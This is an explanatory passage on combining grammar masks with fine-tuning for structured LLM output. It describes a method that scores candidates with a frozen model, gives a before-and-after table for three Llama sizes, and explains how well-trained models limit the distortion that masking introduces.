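A mask makes the output valid, and fine-tuning can improve the choice among valid outputs. Tuccio and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for combining the two. Their method, GrammarRL, needs no example responses. For each input, the model generates four candidates under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model then computes how probable each candidate is given the input, and how probable the input is given the candidate. The second score penalises vague outputs that would suit any input. Training then makes the candidates with higher combined scores more likely.

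The frozen copy scores the candidates without the mask, because masked probabilities can make an unlikely sequence look likely. If the grammar allows only one token at some point, that token's masked probability is 1 even if the model gave it 0.001.

The table compares three Llama models before and after this training. All of them used the mask and always took the most probable allowed token. Each score has a maximum of 1:

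| Task | 1B, before and after | 3B, before and after | 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to sign-language notation | 0.342 → 0.570 | 0.628 → 0.686 | 0.611 → 0.754 |
| Classifying scientific abstracts, in JSON | 0.384 → 0.394 | 0.442 → 0.492 | 0.478 → 0.560 |
| Finding names in news text, in JSON | 0.435 → 0.578 | 0.681 → 0.812 | 0.752 → 0.787 |

The average gain was 9.8 points, all of it in content, since the outputs followed the grammar in both cases. Tuccio and colleagues trained each model only once, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ. Training was not always the best option. On finding names, the untrained 8B model scored 0.857 with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and selects the most probable complete one. Beam search roughly tripled the compute needed for generation. Changing the grammar also requires retraining the model,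 whereas a mask needs only the new grammar.

The experiments did not test the trained models without a mask, so they can't show how much validity training alone would have achieved. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that training alone can achieve high validity without reaching 100%.

Fine-tuning on formatted examples also limits the distortion from masking. If the email assistant produces valid JSON 99.6% of the time without a mask, masking has only the remaining 0.4% of the probability to distribute among valid outputs. It never lowers the probability of a valid output, because each renormalisation divides by a number no greater than one. The share of outputs with any given property, such as marking an email as urgent, can therefore differ by at most 0.4 percentage points from the share among valid outputs produced without a mask. In the example with A and B, only 18% of the model's outputs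 were valid, and masking changed A's share by 40 points. A company that has trained its model well on the format can usually add a plain mask without any of the corrections, but one that relies on the mask to impose an unfamiliar format has to check the content much more carefully.
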